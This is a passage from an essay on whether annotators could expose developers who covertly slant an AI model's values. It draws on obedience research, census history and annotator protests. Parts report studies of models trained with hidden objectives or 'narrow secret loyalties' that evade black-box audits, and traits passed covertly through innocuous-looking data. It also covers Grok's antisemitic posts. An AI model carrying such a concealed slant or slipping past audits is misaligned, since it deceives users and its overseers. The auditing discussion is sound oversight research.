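Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, started instead from the differences between the two answers in each pair. They converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted one list from the other and trained a small network to express the result using 32 features, of which about four apply to any given pair. A language model read examples of each feature and described it in words, and another checked the description against up to 300 further pairs. The researchers then estimated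 how much each feature affected the annotators' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bz + cl)))

Here z is how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, and l is the difference in their lengths. The baseline a and the weights b and c come from the data. A large b means the feature predicts which answer annotators choose, even after allowing for their preference for longer ones.

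The researchers applied this method to seven widely used datasets. A conventional reward model predicted people's choices better than guessing, and the features achieved about two-thirds of that improvement, so someone who read the 32 descriptions would understand much, but not all, of what a model would learn from the data. Among Chatbot Arena's users, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and people often chose a toxic answer over a proper refusal. The method also identified the comparisons responsible for this pattern. When the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 clearest examples, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. An investigator could use the same information to find out who labelled a suspicious group of comparisons and which guideline they were following.

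Such a finding could easily mislead. In Community Alignment, one of the datasets, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability wasn't relevant to what the users had asked. Without that check, the result looks like hostility to environmentalism, even though three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues still warned that a reward model might learn to penalise the subject in general.

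Differences between annotators might help to distinguish an instruction from a matter of taste. In the same dataset, most people preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. If annotators of all political opinions chose warm answers about the minister but not about rivals, a shared instruction would be more likely than coincidence. The pattern would not show who wrote the instruction or whether it had been approved.

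Findeis and colleagues say their method can't show what annotators were thinking. A recovered rule may match the choices without having caused them, and different sets of rules can fit the same data equally well. The method's default settings would also miss favouritism on a narrow subject, because they discard any rule that applies to less than 10% of the comparisons. If 1% of a dataset of 100,000 comparisons concerned the finance minister, those 1,000 comparisons would be enough to detect a 55/45 slant, which requires 780, but the method would discard the rule. A 32-feature summary could easily miss the subject too.

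An investigator can avoid this problem by examining only the comparisons about the minister, but has to suspect the minister first. Without a suspect, the investigator would have to check every politician, and checking 200 of them at the 5% standard would produce about ten false alarms in neutral data. A stricter standard that keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% raises the requirement from 780 comparisons to about 2,000 for each politician. A tip from an annotator who has seen an odd rule would be very useful, even if it proved nothing by itself, because the investigator would know which politician to check.

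In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, auditors examined a finished model to find a hidden objective that its makers had trained into it. Those with access to the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, found the objective. A team that could only send the model questions and read its answers through an API did not, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). Because the successful auditors had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show how well they would have done with the data alone.

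Goyal and colleagues found in simulated audits that the best kind of access depends on the question. For estimating how differently a model treated two groups, more queries and a larger auditing program mattered more than access to the model's inner workings. That access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had tampered with the answers it reported. Both tests used small classifiers rather than chatbots, but they suggest that an auditor with a specific suspicion about the minister mainly needs a lot of answers, and needs to see inside the model if those answers can't be trusted.

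*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026) reported that inspecting the training data flagged what testing the finished models mostly missed.

However, inspecting data may not reveal the values it teaches. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) found that one language model can pass behavioural traits to another through data that looks innocuous. Liu and colleagues' slanted models did something similar through their answers to ordinary test questions. A tool that describes such data in words might notice no more than an annotator would, and the four tests would be of little use because the text itself would favour nobody and contradict nothing. The finding concerns data written by a model, so it doesn't mean that annotators' own comparisons are full of hidden traits. To rule out this kind of influence, a company would need to know which model wrote each batch of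 data and what that model had learned to favour. Curation staff may have access to those records, but annotators almost certainly won't.

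## Why officials and clerks go along with wrongdoing

Workers who recognise misuse may carry on anyway. Forethought's case for workers as a check relies on people's reluctance to do wrong, yet clerks, technicians and officials have often helped with terrible things without being threatened. Psychologists have studied the reasons in laboratories since the 1960s, and historians and political scientists have done so in government offices. None of this research concerned people who grade chatbots, so it applies only where data work shares the conditions that produced obedience.

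### Milgram's experiments

The best-known evidence comes from *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), by the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram. He advertised a study of memory and recruited 40 men, including postal clerks, teachers, salesmen and engineers. Each had to test a "learner" in the next room on pairs of words and give him an electric shock for every mistake, rising in 15-volt steps from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was Milgram's accomplice, and the shocks weren't real. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering, and after 315 volts he made no sound. The experimenter had four set replies for a participant who hesitated, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on".

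Twenty-six of the 40 men went to 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300. Milgram had described the experiment to 14 psychology students, who predicted on average that 1.2% of people would reach 450 volts. Money doesn't explain the result, because the men knew they could keep their $4.50 whatever they did. Many of them were visibly distressed, sweating, trembling or stuttering, and 14 laughed nervously.

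Milgram later ran more than 20 variations. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the results against Milgram's handwritten data sheets and combined 21 of the conditions. Across these, 323 of 740 participants (43.6%) obeyed to the end, so the famous figure of about two-thirds isn't typical of the series. The table gives some of the conditions.

| Condition | Fully obedient |
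|---|---|
| Learner is silent until he pounds on the wall | 26 of 40 |
| Learner protests aloud from the next room | 25 of 40 |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Participant only reads out the words, and someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Experimenter goes away and leaves a phone number | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters give opposite orders | 4 of 20 |
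| Participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 |

In the condition closest to data work, participants read out the words while an apparent colleague pressed the switches. Nearly all of them carried on. In *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram says they excused themselves by putting the responsibility on the man at the switch. He thought people often behave this way when they are "only an intermediate link in a chain of actions". An annotator's chain is longer, since a label passes through a reward model and a round of training before it affects what a user reads.

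People were more likely to refuse when they saw others refuse. In one version of Milgram's obedience experiment, two actors playing fellow teachers refused to keep giving shocks, and 36 of the 40 real participants stopped too. Annotators who work alone would seldom see anyone refuse.

To separate these influences, Haslam and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature of a condition multiplies the odds of full obedience. Having only the subsidiary task multiplied the odds by about nine (log-odds coefficient 2.22), while the refusing peers cut them to about a twelfth (−2.49). Leaving the shock level to the participants had the largest effect, cutting the odds to about a sixteenth (−2.79). People rarely gave the highest shock unless somebody told them to, which fits the earlier point that a developer can't get a consistent slant from annotators without writing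 it down.

These multipliers look more precise than they are. Only one condition of 40 people tested the subsidiary task, and only one tested peers who refused, so anything else unusual about those sessions would distort the estimate. Haslam and colleagues also point out that recordings show the experimenter often going beyond his four replies, and that many participants seem to have doubted the set-up. Participants who suspected the shocks were fake weren't really choosing between obedience and conscience.

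In an Australian experiment published in 1974, Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann had some participants pass on the order to give a shock and others carry it out. Those who passed on the order were more likely to obey to the end.

*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) measured brain activity in people who gave or relayed orders to hurt someone. Participants in a scanner sent orders to a person who could give a victim a real, mildly painful shock. They earned a little money for each shock and saw the victim's hand twitch on a video feed. In some rounds they made the decision themselves, and in others they passed on the experimenter's. Brain regions associated with empathy responded about equally in both roles, but less than in an earlier study where participants pressed the shock button themselves. Distance from the act may therefore weaken people's reactions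 even when the decision is their own.

The scans came from only 23 people, and the comparison with people who gave the shocks was between two separate studies. The researchers also had to leave out the scans of 12 participants who ordered too few shocks to analyse, so the result is missing some of the people most reluctant to hurt anyone.

### Explanations from organisations

Experiments can show that people obey in a single session. Four influential accounts try to explain how people come to obey in workplaces over months or years.

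The social psychologists Herbert Kelman and V. Lee Hamilton developed theirs in *Crimes of Obedience* (1989), which begins with the My Lai massacre of 1968, when American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians. They argued that authorization removes the need to choose. When an order comes from someone with an apparent right to give it, people feel that the decision has already been made and that their usual moral rules don't apply. Routinization then removes the occasions for second thoughts by breaking the work into steps and directing people's attention to doing each one properly. (Their third process, dehumanization, has less to do with data work.)

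A guideline both authorizes the work and makes it routine. It arrives through the vendor's usual portal in the usual format, and an annotator who applies it 50 times a day won't reconsider it each time. Small steps may also make it easier to continue. Milgram's participants began with a shock of 15 volts, and each later shock was only slightly stronger than the last. A client that updates its guidelines as often as Apple does could introduce a slant so gradually that no single update gave anyone an obvious reason to stop.

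The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the way people keep their moral standards but stop applying them to their own conduct. They give what they are doing a mild name, compare it with something worse, say that a superior is responsible or that everyone is, or avoid thinking about the consequences. For example, a rule that rewards warmth about a finance minister could easily be called a rule about "tone". Much of the evidence for Bandura's theory comes from questionnaires, which show that people who accept such excuses also tend to behave worse, but they may have behaved badly first and found the excuse afterwards.

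The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for it. Thompson thought that officials should still answer for their own contributions, but someone inside the organisation may reason that somebody else should object.

That would weaken the argument that a large workforce is hard to corrupt. The earlier arithmetic assumed that each worker's chance of exposing misuse stays the same however many others there are. Suppose instead that it shrinks in proportion. A lone witness would have a 50% chance of exposing a rule, and each of n witnesses has a chance of 0.5/n. The probability that at least one of them does so is

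1 − (1 − 0.5/n)ⁿ

The chance of exposure is about 40% with 10 witnesses and about 39% with 5,000, so on these invented numbers, adding witnesses makes exposure slightly less likely. Annotators probably fall somewhere between the two assumptions, because a few people in any large group will act regardless of what the others do.

The explanations so far assume that people at least suspect something is wrong. In *Unmasking Administrative Evil* (1998), the public administration scholars Guy Adams and Danny Balfour were more worried about people who don't. They argued that modern organisations train professionals to treat problems as technical, so officials can contribute to great harm while believing they are doing their jobs well and correctly. Labour researchers describe annotators in much the same way in their account of symbolic power.

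Adams and Balfour relied on historical cases, including the Holocaust and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. These cases can show how technical language hid wrongdoing, but not how often that happens, because many offices use the same language for harmless work. An annotator who is used to technical-sounding rules has usually been right to trust them.

### Followers who believe in the project

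Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam who reanalysed Milgram's data) think most of these accounts make people too passive. *Working Toward the Experimenter* (Reicher, Haslam and Smith, 2012) argues that people who do harm under a leader often identify with the leader's goals and look for ways to advance them. The paper calls this engaged followership. On this view, Milgram's participants carried on because they believed they were helping science.

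Historians have given the followership account some support. Hannah Arendt portrayed Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, as a bureaucrat who hardly thought about what he was doing. *Shock Treatment*, which defends the followership account, cites more recent research that instead found Nazi functionaries to be committed and inventive. Eichmann's prosecutor also spoke of his "extraordinary zeal and initiative".

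The BBC Prison Study randomly divided men into guards and prisoners. According to *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, the men did not automatically conform to their roles. The prisoners came to identify with each other and successfully challenged the guards' authority. A more equal system followed, but some participants were dissatisfied with it and plotted to set up a much harsher one. Identifying with a group can therefore lead people to resist as well as to oppress.

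Reicher and colleagues tested the theory on Milgram's own results. They asked social psychologists and students to read descriptions of 15 of his conditions and estimate how strongly a participant in each would identify with the experimenter and with the learner. Obedience was higher in the conditions where the readers expected more identification with the experimenter. But the readers were guessing decades after the experiment, and some of them probably knew its results.

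In *Engaged followership and toxic science*, Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) told participants that an online task modelled on Milgram's would advance either neuroscience or social science. They expected people to go further for neuroscience because it seems more like real science, and people did in the first two studies but not in the third.

Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, consider the evidence for engaged followership very weak. In one of Milgram's best-known conditions, expert readers expected participants to identify more with the learner than with the experimenter, yet obedience was among the highest in the series. In another study they cite, participants who believed they were in a commercial marketing test obeyed as much as those who thought it was science.

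The two sides also disagree about the experimenter's four replies. Defenders of engaged followership point out that the first three, which sound like requests, usually worked, while the fourth, a plain order, always led to refusal. They infer that people were cooperating rather than obeying. Grzyb and Dolinski answer that a polite request from someone in charge is still an order in practice, and that the fourth reply contradicted an earlier promise that participants could leave. Annotation guidelines are usually written in the milder style of the first three replies. "Prefer the warmer answer" reads as a request for help with a product, and even annotators who would bristle at an order might go along with it.

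Grzyb and Dolinski also ran a shortened version of the experiment in Poland, which stopped at the tenth switch, or 150 volts. Half of the 80 participants spent eight minutes teaching the learner before testing him. The rest only tested him, as Milgram's participants had. Of those who only tested him, 90% pressed all ten switches, compared with 77.5% of those who had taught him first. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13), though those who had taught him needed significantly more prompting. The result is at best weak evidence that grading a stranger's answers makes it easier to harm the stranger. But the experiment shows that most people will still follow an experimenter to the point where Milgram's learner first demanded to be let out, although the learner in this version never made that demand.

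Some of Milgram's participants may also have obeyed because refusing was embarrassing. Grzyb and Dolinski report an analysis that divided his conditions by whether a participant who wanted to stop had to confront the experimenter. An average of about 55% obeyed to the end in the conditions that required a confrontation, compared with about 11% in those that didn't. Milgram thought that people were afraid of seeming rude.

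If engaged followership is right, a freelancer on a project with a code name should be less willing to cooperate in misuse than an employee who admires the company, because the freelancer doesn't know whose project it is. The marketing test result suggests that the freelancer may go along anyway. Embarrassment, at least, should be a smaller obstacle to refusing, because the freelancer can leave by closing a browser window.

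### Officials who kept the records

The people who ran censuses and population registers resemble data workers more closely than most other clerks in history do. They sorted people into categories according to written rules, and other officials later used the results. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) reviews ten cases in which population data contributed to serious human rights abuses, or in which statisticians tried to develop systems that probably would have.

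The Netherlands had introduced a thorough population register before the German invasion. In 1938 the head of the country's statistical office proudly described how the register would follow each person "from cradle to grave". By early 1941 J. L. Lentz, who ran the registration office, had adapted it to produce special registers of Jews and Roma. The authorities used these registers and identity cards to find people for deportation. About 73% of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40% of Jews in Belgium and 25% in France. Jewish refugees in the Netherlands had a lower death rate than Dutch Jews, although they had fewer local connections. According to Seltzer and Anderson, the best explanation is that many refugees had avoided registration.

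Popular histories often contrast Lentz with René Carmille, who ran the national statistical service in France under the Vichy government. Edwin Black's *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001) made him famous as a saboteur. In that account, Carmille worked secretly for the Resistance and made sure his punch-card machines never recorded the answers in column 11, which would have identified Jews. The Germans arrested him in 1944, and he died in the Dachau concentration camp the following year.

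Seltzer and Anderson group Carmille with Lentz. Drawing on a 1996 French report edited by the historian René Rémond, they say that Carmille used the political climate of the occupation to propose ambitious new data collection, which put vulnerable people at further risk. They attribute this mainly to bureaucratic opportunism and professional zeal, though they stress that the officials they discuss were linked to very different levels of abuse.

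The dispute is partly about Carmille's intentions and partly about which of his actions count. He could have wanted a national register for professional reasons in 1941 and still have obstructed its use against Jews. His arrest and death are strong evidence that he worked against the Germans, but they don't prove that he sabotaged the census. The lower death rate in France doesn't prove it either, because France differed from the Netherlands in many other ways, including its size and the large area that German troops did not occupy until late 1942. Successful sabotage also leaves few records, since a saboteur needs the failure to look like an ordinary delay. An annotator who secretly resisted a guideline would have the same difficulty proving it later.

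US officials helped with a grave abuse even though they had no occupying army to fear. Two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau released the first of several special reports on people of Japanese ancestry. It later gave the army maps showing how many of them lived on each city block, and sent one of its most senior technical staff, Calvert Dedrick, to San Francisco to help with their removal and internment. Even before Congress changed the law that protected confidential census information on individuals, the bureau's director indicated he was willing to let defence officials check it.

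The maps contained no names, so they were easier to regard as ordinary statistics. Seltzer and Anderson note that statisticians have generally denied responsibility for harm done with published totals, and that totals for very small areas can be detailed enough to guide soldiers to the right street. A bias split between two vendors' tasks would be similarly hidden.

Seltzer and Anderson found that opportunism and professional zeal seemed more decisive than ideology, patriotism or fear across the twentieth-century cases. Several of the officials had distinguished careers, and a crisis gave them the authority, staff or equipment to carry out plans they already had. Seltzer and Anderson warn that their cases aren't necessarily representative. They looked for abuses that had left documents behind, so an official who quietly turned down a request would be unlikely to appear. Motives are also hard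 to establish from memos, because a frightened official may write as eagerly as an ambitious one.

### Civil servants who object

Most of this evidence comes from people who cooperated. Political scientists have also studied officials who work against their own superiors, a practice that the public administration scholar Rosemary O'Leary calls guerrilla government. In a famous example, Miles Taylor, an appointee in the Department of Homeland Security, wrote anonymously in the *New York Times* in 2018 that officials in Donald Trump's administration were trying to frustrate parts of his agenda.

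*Exit, Voice, and Sabotage* (Schuster, Mikkelsen and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2017 survey of Brazilian federal officials serving under President Michel Temer. Temer had come to power after an impeachment that many observers considered undemocratic, and a recording had recently emerged in which he seemed to be discussing bribes. His approval rating fell as low as 3%. The researchers asked officials to imagine that management insisted on a policy they were convinced was against the public interest and could cause significant harm, and to say how often they would expect to react in various ways.

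About 64% said they would often or always try to persuade management to stop the policy, and 34% would be prepared to quit. As for sabotage, 38% would privately urge colleagues not to carry out the policy, 30% would secretly inform outside groups or the media, 25% would quietly disobey, and 24% would undermine the policy within their agency. Only 7.5% would rarely or never do any of these things.

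These figures are much more encouraging than Milgram's, but they reflect what people expect they would do. Milgram's psychology students wrongly predicted how other people would behave, and in an experiment by Piero Bocchiaro and colleagues, far fewer people refused or reported an unethical request than people in a separate group said they themselves would. Only 15% of the Brazilian officials responded to the survey, and fewer than half of those completed the questions on sabotage. Respondents also had to assume they were convinced the policy was harmful, which removes the doubt most annotators would feel.

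Even if far fewer people leak than say they would, a leak might still be likely in a big workforce. If one in 300 of the people who say they would inform outsiders actually did so, about one worker in a thousand would leak. In the earlier example, that rate made exposure 99% likely with 5,000 annotators, as long as they recognised the misuse and acted independently.

The officials' working conditions limit how far this reasoning applies. Most career civil servants in Brazil have permanent contracts, strong protection against dismissal and a union. About two-fifths of the survey's respondents had worked in government for more than 20 years. Schuster and colleagues found that officials who thought they could easily lose their jobs, and those who worked under close supervision, were less willing to engage in sabotage. Neither group was significantly less willing to raise objections with management.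 Freelancers have less job security and closer supervision than these officials if a vendor can remove them overnight and takes screenshots of their work every minute.

The link between job security and sabotage may not hold everywhere. An earlier survey of US federal employees by Hollibaugh, Miles and Newswander found that the likelihood and type of punishment had no significant effect. Schuster and colleagues suggest that keeping a government job may matter more in Brazil because the private sector offers fewer good alternatives. By the same reasoning, the threat of removal should most affect annotators with few other ways to earn a living.

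Officials more committed to public service were more willing to object, sabotage and leave. Schuster and colleagues therefore expect resistance to weaken over time, because the people most likely to resist are also the most likely to leave. This could happen quickly in data work, where projects may last only weeks and a vendor can easily replace anyone who drops out. A developer might never have to dismiss dissenters if they all move to other projects.

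Officials who sabotage a policy may simply be partisans, as may annotators who object to a guideline. Schuster and colleagues chose Temer's presidency partly to avoid this problem.

### How far the comparison holds

Annotators do small tasks, are far from any harm, and have good reason to trust the people who wrote the guideline. In laboratory experiments, small tasks and distance from harm made people more likely to obey. Trust probably has a stronger effect in data work than it did in Milgram's experiments at Yale, where participants could hear a man pounding on a wall and had some reason to doubt the experimenter's assurances. An annotator comparing two paragraphs about a finance minister has no similar sign that something may be wrong.

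The comparison is less exact, though, because annotation has no victim. Milgram measured whether people would act against a strong and nearly universal objection to hurting someone. Choosing the warmer of two paragraphs doesn't provoke that objection, so annotators who do it may not be suppressing their consciences. They would be complicit only in the broad sense of contributing to a wrong that others direct. Appeals to courage are unlikely to affect them much, because they mainly lack a reason to think courage is needed.

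State coercion mostly doesn't apply to annotators either. Officials in occupied Europe could reasonably fear arrest, while most annotators risk only their income. But even that is more than participants risked in Milgram's experiments, where the experimenter couldn't punish them or withhold their pay. The experiments may therefore understate the pressure to comply for annotators who depend on the work.

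Other differences make annotators freer than Milgram's participants. When the experimenter left the room, the number of participants who obeyed fell from 25 of 40 to 9 of 40, and most annotators never meet the person who wrote their instructions. Monitoring software partly replaces the experimenter, but it can't easily distinguish a reluctant rating from a careless one. A published behaviour document may also act like the second experimenter in the condition where two experimenters disagreed. An annotator who finds that a guideline contradicts the document can choose between two authorities, which is easier than defying the only one.

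Professional identity matters more for curation staff than for annotators. A freelancer paid by the task has no career to advance by favouring the minister, and no technical project to perfect as the census officials had with their register. An engineer told to filter articles critical of the minister out of the training text is more like those officials, because the request comes from a superior and poses an interesting technical problem, and solving it well could lead to a promotion.

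## How annotators have objected and what it changed

Some evidence on obedience comes from researchers who have spent time inside annotation companies. They found many questions about what clients wanted but very little open disagreement. The exceptions include a team in the United States that stopped a project until the client changed it, protests at xAI, and a long dispute among the people who rate Google's AI.

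### Fieldwork at annotation companies

In mid-2019, Miceli and colleagues spent several weeks at two companies that label images, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. They watched projects, sometimes taking part, and conducted 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers, including managers at larger vendors. The Buenos Aires company employed about 200 people, mostly from very poor neighbourhoods, and paid them $1.70 an hour. The Sofia company relied on about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East.

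One client in Sofia wanted annotators to sort faces in ordinary phone photos by sex, age and ethnicity, using seven ethnic labels. Ali, the annotator who managed the project, said nobody had asked him any questions about it. When an interviewer doubted that anyone could tell from a photo whether a person was over 65, Ali zoomed in on the skin around the eyes and said, "Everything is clear!" The company's founder thought the project was one of her most controversial, but she said that if annotators were unsure of a label, the company asked the client and "we usually obey everything that they say".

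On one project, a potential client gave the Buenos Aires team unusual freedom by letting it invent its own categories for vehicles at a petrol station, but the team mostly tried to guess what the client would like. One reviewer remembered an earlier job on which she had been certain of her interpretation until the client rejected it, and she had concluded that she was wrong all along. She took questions she couldn't answer to her team leader, who passed them to quality control and then to the client. Annotators at both companies raised doubts to find out what the client wanted rather than to dispute it.

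Miceli and colleagues may have missed some dissent. The Sofia founder had proposed the people they interviewed there, and many of them spoke too little English to explain complicated misgivings. The researchers also recorded "moments of subversion" among the themes in their notes, so the annotators didn't always obey.

Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022), in *Whose AI Dream?*, reached a similar conclusion about India. The three Google researchers interviewed 25 annotators, 10 people who managed annotation work in various countries, and 12 who used the resulting data. The annotators "rarely questioned the power" that managers and clients had over them. Their companies tended to raise the daily target as soon as most people could meet it, and many annotators were taken aback when the interviewers asked what would happen if they missed it.

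However, some of these annotators had tried to argue. One client rejected a batch of road images because the annotators hadn't separated dry grass from gravel, which the original guideline hadn't asked for. An annotator pointed out that where there was a fence, the car would never get near the grass, so the distinction made no difference. His superiors dismissed this as laziness. Only one of the 25 described a client adopting a suggestion, which was for a magnifying-glass icon in the labelling software. Annotators who have seen objections dismissed a few times may keep quiet because they expect nobody to listen, even if they don't accept the rule.

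Both studies mainly involved images, and most of Wang and colleagues' annotators worked on data for self-driving cars. Annotators might object more readily to a rule about politics than to one about where a pedestrian's outline ends, since few people have strong convictions about outlines. But the more recent review by Munir and colleagues gives little support for this, because it describes workers guessing at what clients want.

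Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, suggest another reason for the silence. They point to sixty years of research showing that people will answer questions even when they have no real opinion, or make up a preference on the spot from cues in the question. They argue that this is common for the value judgements that matter most in training AI. An annotator with no view on how warmly a chatbot should describe a finance minister has no objection to suppress when following the guideline.

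That can change when someone asks annotators to think about their judgements. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) had annotators reflect on how their identities and memories affected their fairness ratings. Several became more aware of the limits of their own perspective, and some revised their ratings. Others found the questions intrusive or tiring and selectively withdrew, which the study treats as a form of refusal. These annotators were protecting their privacy and energy rather than resisting a biased rule, but the result shows that annotators don't automatically do everything they are asked to do.

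### A team that stopped work

The best-documented successful objection comes from workers at DataWorks, an experimental data company within a US university. The company hires people from groups with little access to computing careers and pays them a salary with health insurance. *When Workers Want to Say No* (DiSalvo, Rothschild and colleagues, 2024) describes how its workers, who were all Black Americans at the time, challenged a project on African American Vernacular English.

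They had already attended about three and a half months of weekly workshops on machine learning and the harm that data can do. In one exercise, they drew up questions to ask about any new dataset. A few months later, a researcher at another institution asked them to judge whether short statements, some from social media and some written by an algorithm, were examples of the dialect. The client had chosen DataWorks over an online platform to get people who knew the dialect.

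Many of the statements were offensive, and the workers objected to those first. Then they began to doubt the project itself. "Who really wants to be able to identify Black speakers?" one asked. Several feared that someone could use the technology to hurt their community. They asked to meet the client, and everyone at DataWorks agreed to suspend the work in the meantime.

The first meeting went badly because the graduate student in charge couldn't reassure the workers. Several weeks later he returned with three changes. The client would filter out profanity, workers could mark a statement as "concerning" as well as correct or incorrect, and a text box would let them explain why. The workers completed the first batch, but the second still contained offensive material, and some newly hired workers raised the same objections. This time the lead investigator came to answer questions. The client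 removed the offensive statements under a stricter procedure. The workers wrote an agreement on how the client could use the data, and they finished the job only after the lead investigator had signed it.

DiSalvo and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would be nearly impossible to enforce, but it gave the workers a say in what the data was for, which hardly any annotator gets. They needed a lot of help to get it. They knew the client, could meet it in person, had learned how such data might be used, and kept receiving their normal wages while they refused to label anything. The university also subsidised the company. A freelancer on a code-named project has none of these advantages, and even at DataWorks the client didn't properly fix the first problem until the workers had objected twice.

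### Protests at xAI

Tutors at xAI knew whose model they were training and could talk to each other on the company's Slack. After Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler in July 2025, some of them protested there, and one announced their resignation.

The tutors were reacting to posts that millions of people could see. xAI blamed outdated code separate from the language model, which would mean the tutors' work wasn't at fault. Czopek thought Grok's training had probably played a role, along with the material it drew on. Either way, xAI's apology and repairs can't be credited to the tutors, because the posts had also caused outrage outside the company. No similar Slack protest has been reported over the guidelines on looking out for "woke ideology", although some tutors disliked them enough to describe them to a journalist.

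Earlier that year, xAI had asked tutors to record videos of their faces for a project called Skippy, meant to help Grok interpret facial expressions. According to Business Insider, more than 200 employees took part, and the consent form gave the company lasting rights to use their likenesses. Some tutors refused because they worried about what xAI might do with the recordings.

Tutors who refused to be filmed kept their faces out of the dataset, and nobody else could supply them. Refusing to label data usually doesn't work this way, because if a tutor declines to compare two answers about a politician, a colleague can do it instead. xAI could still go ahead with the people who had agreed, and it continued to ask staff for personal material. OECD's *xAI Delays Payment for Employee Tax Data Used in Grok AI Training* (2026) records that the company collected employees' tax returns to train Grok.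 It had promised them $420 but had not paid as of May 2026.

In September 2025 xAI laid off at least 500 of the roughly 1,500 people on its annotation team. In an email to staff, the company called this a "strategic pivot" from generalist tutors to specialists in fields such as science and finance, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. The night before, xAI had asked the team to take tests in these and other subjects, and it was advertising for specialists at the time. It cut off the laid-off workers' access to its systems immediately but promised to pay them until their contracts ended or until 30 November.

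There is no public evidence that xAI made the layoffs in retaliation for the protests. Dismissing a third of the team would have been a poorly targeted way to punish a few critics, and the company gave a business reason that matched its hiring. The layoffs may still have made later objections less likely, because they removed many people who could have compared a new guideline with an old one.

### Google's outsourced raters

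Google relies on thousands of workers at GlobalLogic, which Hitachi owns, to rate its Gemini chatbot and AI search summaries. Their disputes have mainly been about pay and working conditions. In February, Fortune (2025) reported a complaint to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces workers' right to organise, alleging that managers had illegally silenced staff who discussed their pay. One manager had told workers that such matters were "more of a one-on-one thing" and encouraged them to share jokes instead.

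That September, the *Guardian* spoke to ten of Google's AI trainers who had become disillusioned with the job. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* summarises their complaints, which included isolation from colleagues and ever tighter deadlines. Some also felt they were helping to release an unsafe product. Some of the dismissed raters believed they were fired for speaking up. Google said that the raters worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, and that those companies were responsible for their employment.

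In 2023 a union accused Google of retaliating against people who worked on its help pages through the consulting company Accenture. One of these workers told Fortune (2023) that she worked far more closely with Google's staff than with Accenture's managers. Google said it was normal for some contractors to work with its employees and use its systems.

Dozens of unionised YouTube Music workers, whom Google employed through Cognizant, got further. The labour board decided that Google and Cognizant were their joint employers, which would have obliged both companies to negotiate. In 2024, while some of the workers were telling Austin's city council that the companies still refused to negotiate, a colleague announced that the whole team had just lost their jobs (Fortune, 2024). Google said that the contract had reached its agreed end.

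The timing of a dismissal doesn't prove retaliation, especially in an industry where projects often end. But workers deciding whether to object will see that people who objected lost their jobs, whatever the reason. They may also find that the vendor can't change a rule and the developer won't discuss it.

### What the objections were about

Most of these objections weren't about value-shaping instructions. The xAI tutors protested about Grok's public behaviour and the use of their faces, and Google's raters objected mainly to how their employers treated them. The Indian annotator disputed an instruction, but on technical grounds. Only the DataWorks team openly challenged the purpose of the data, and its members were labelling their own dialect for a technology that might be used against people like them.

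Published cases are a biased sample because a layoff is more likely to make news than an annotator quietly asking about a rule. Even so, they suggest that people react most strongly to harm they can see or that affects them personally. The harm from a slight preference for warm answers about a finance minister is neither visible nor personal. Workers also continue with projects they seriously doubt. In the Communications Workers of America survey, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed it would replace their own.

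### What each form of resistance costs

| Form | Main cost to the worker | What it has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Unpaid time, and perhaps a reputation for laziness | Clearer instructions and, in India, a new icon |
| Refusing | Lost pay, except at an employer like DataWorks | Kept some faces out of Skippy; won new terms when a whole team refused |
| Quitting | The income from the job | No known change at xAI |
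| Organising | Time and the risk of dismissal | No known change to Google raters' instructions |
| Leaking | The job, and possibly legal trouble | Public scrutiny, and sometimes revised rules |
| Covert mislabelling | Removal for poor work | No well-documented case |

Asking is the easiest option and the best way to find out whether a strange rule has an innocent explanation, but the question usually goes to the vendor, which may know little more than the annotator does.

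Refusing or quitting mostly just removes the objector from the work. If 500 of 5,000 annotators refused to rate answers about the minister, the other 4,500 could finish the work by doing about 11% more each. All the labels would still follow the rule, so the model would learn the same preference. Refusals can delay a project if replacements are hard to find. They can also spread when other annotators see them, since Milgram's participants usually stopped when they saw others stop, but nobody sees an annotator close a browser window.

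Organising makes refusals visible and the people refusing harder to replace. Google's engineers had some success organising against Project Maven, but few annotators have their bargaining power. Protesting has also become somewhat riskier for employees in the United States. Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reported in September 2026 that the labour board had scrapped tests that gave workers leeway for outbursts during legally protected activity.

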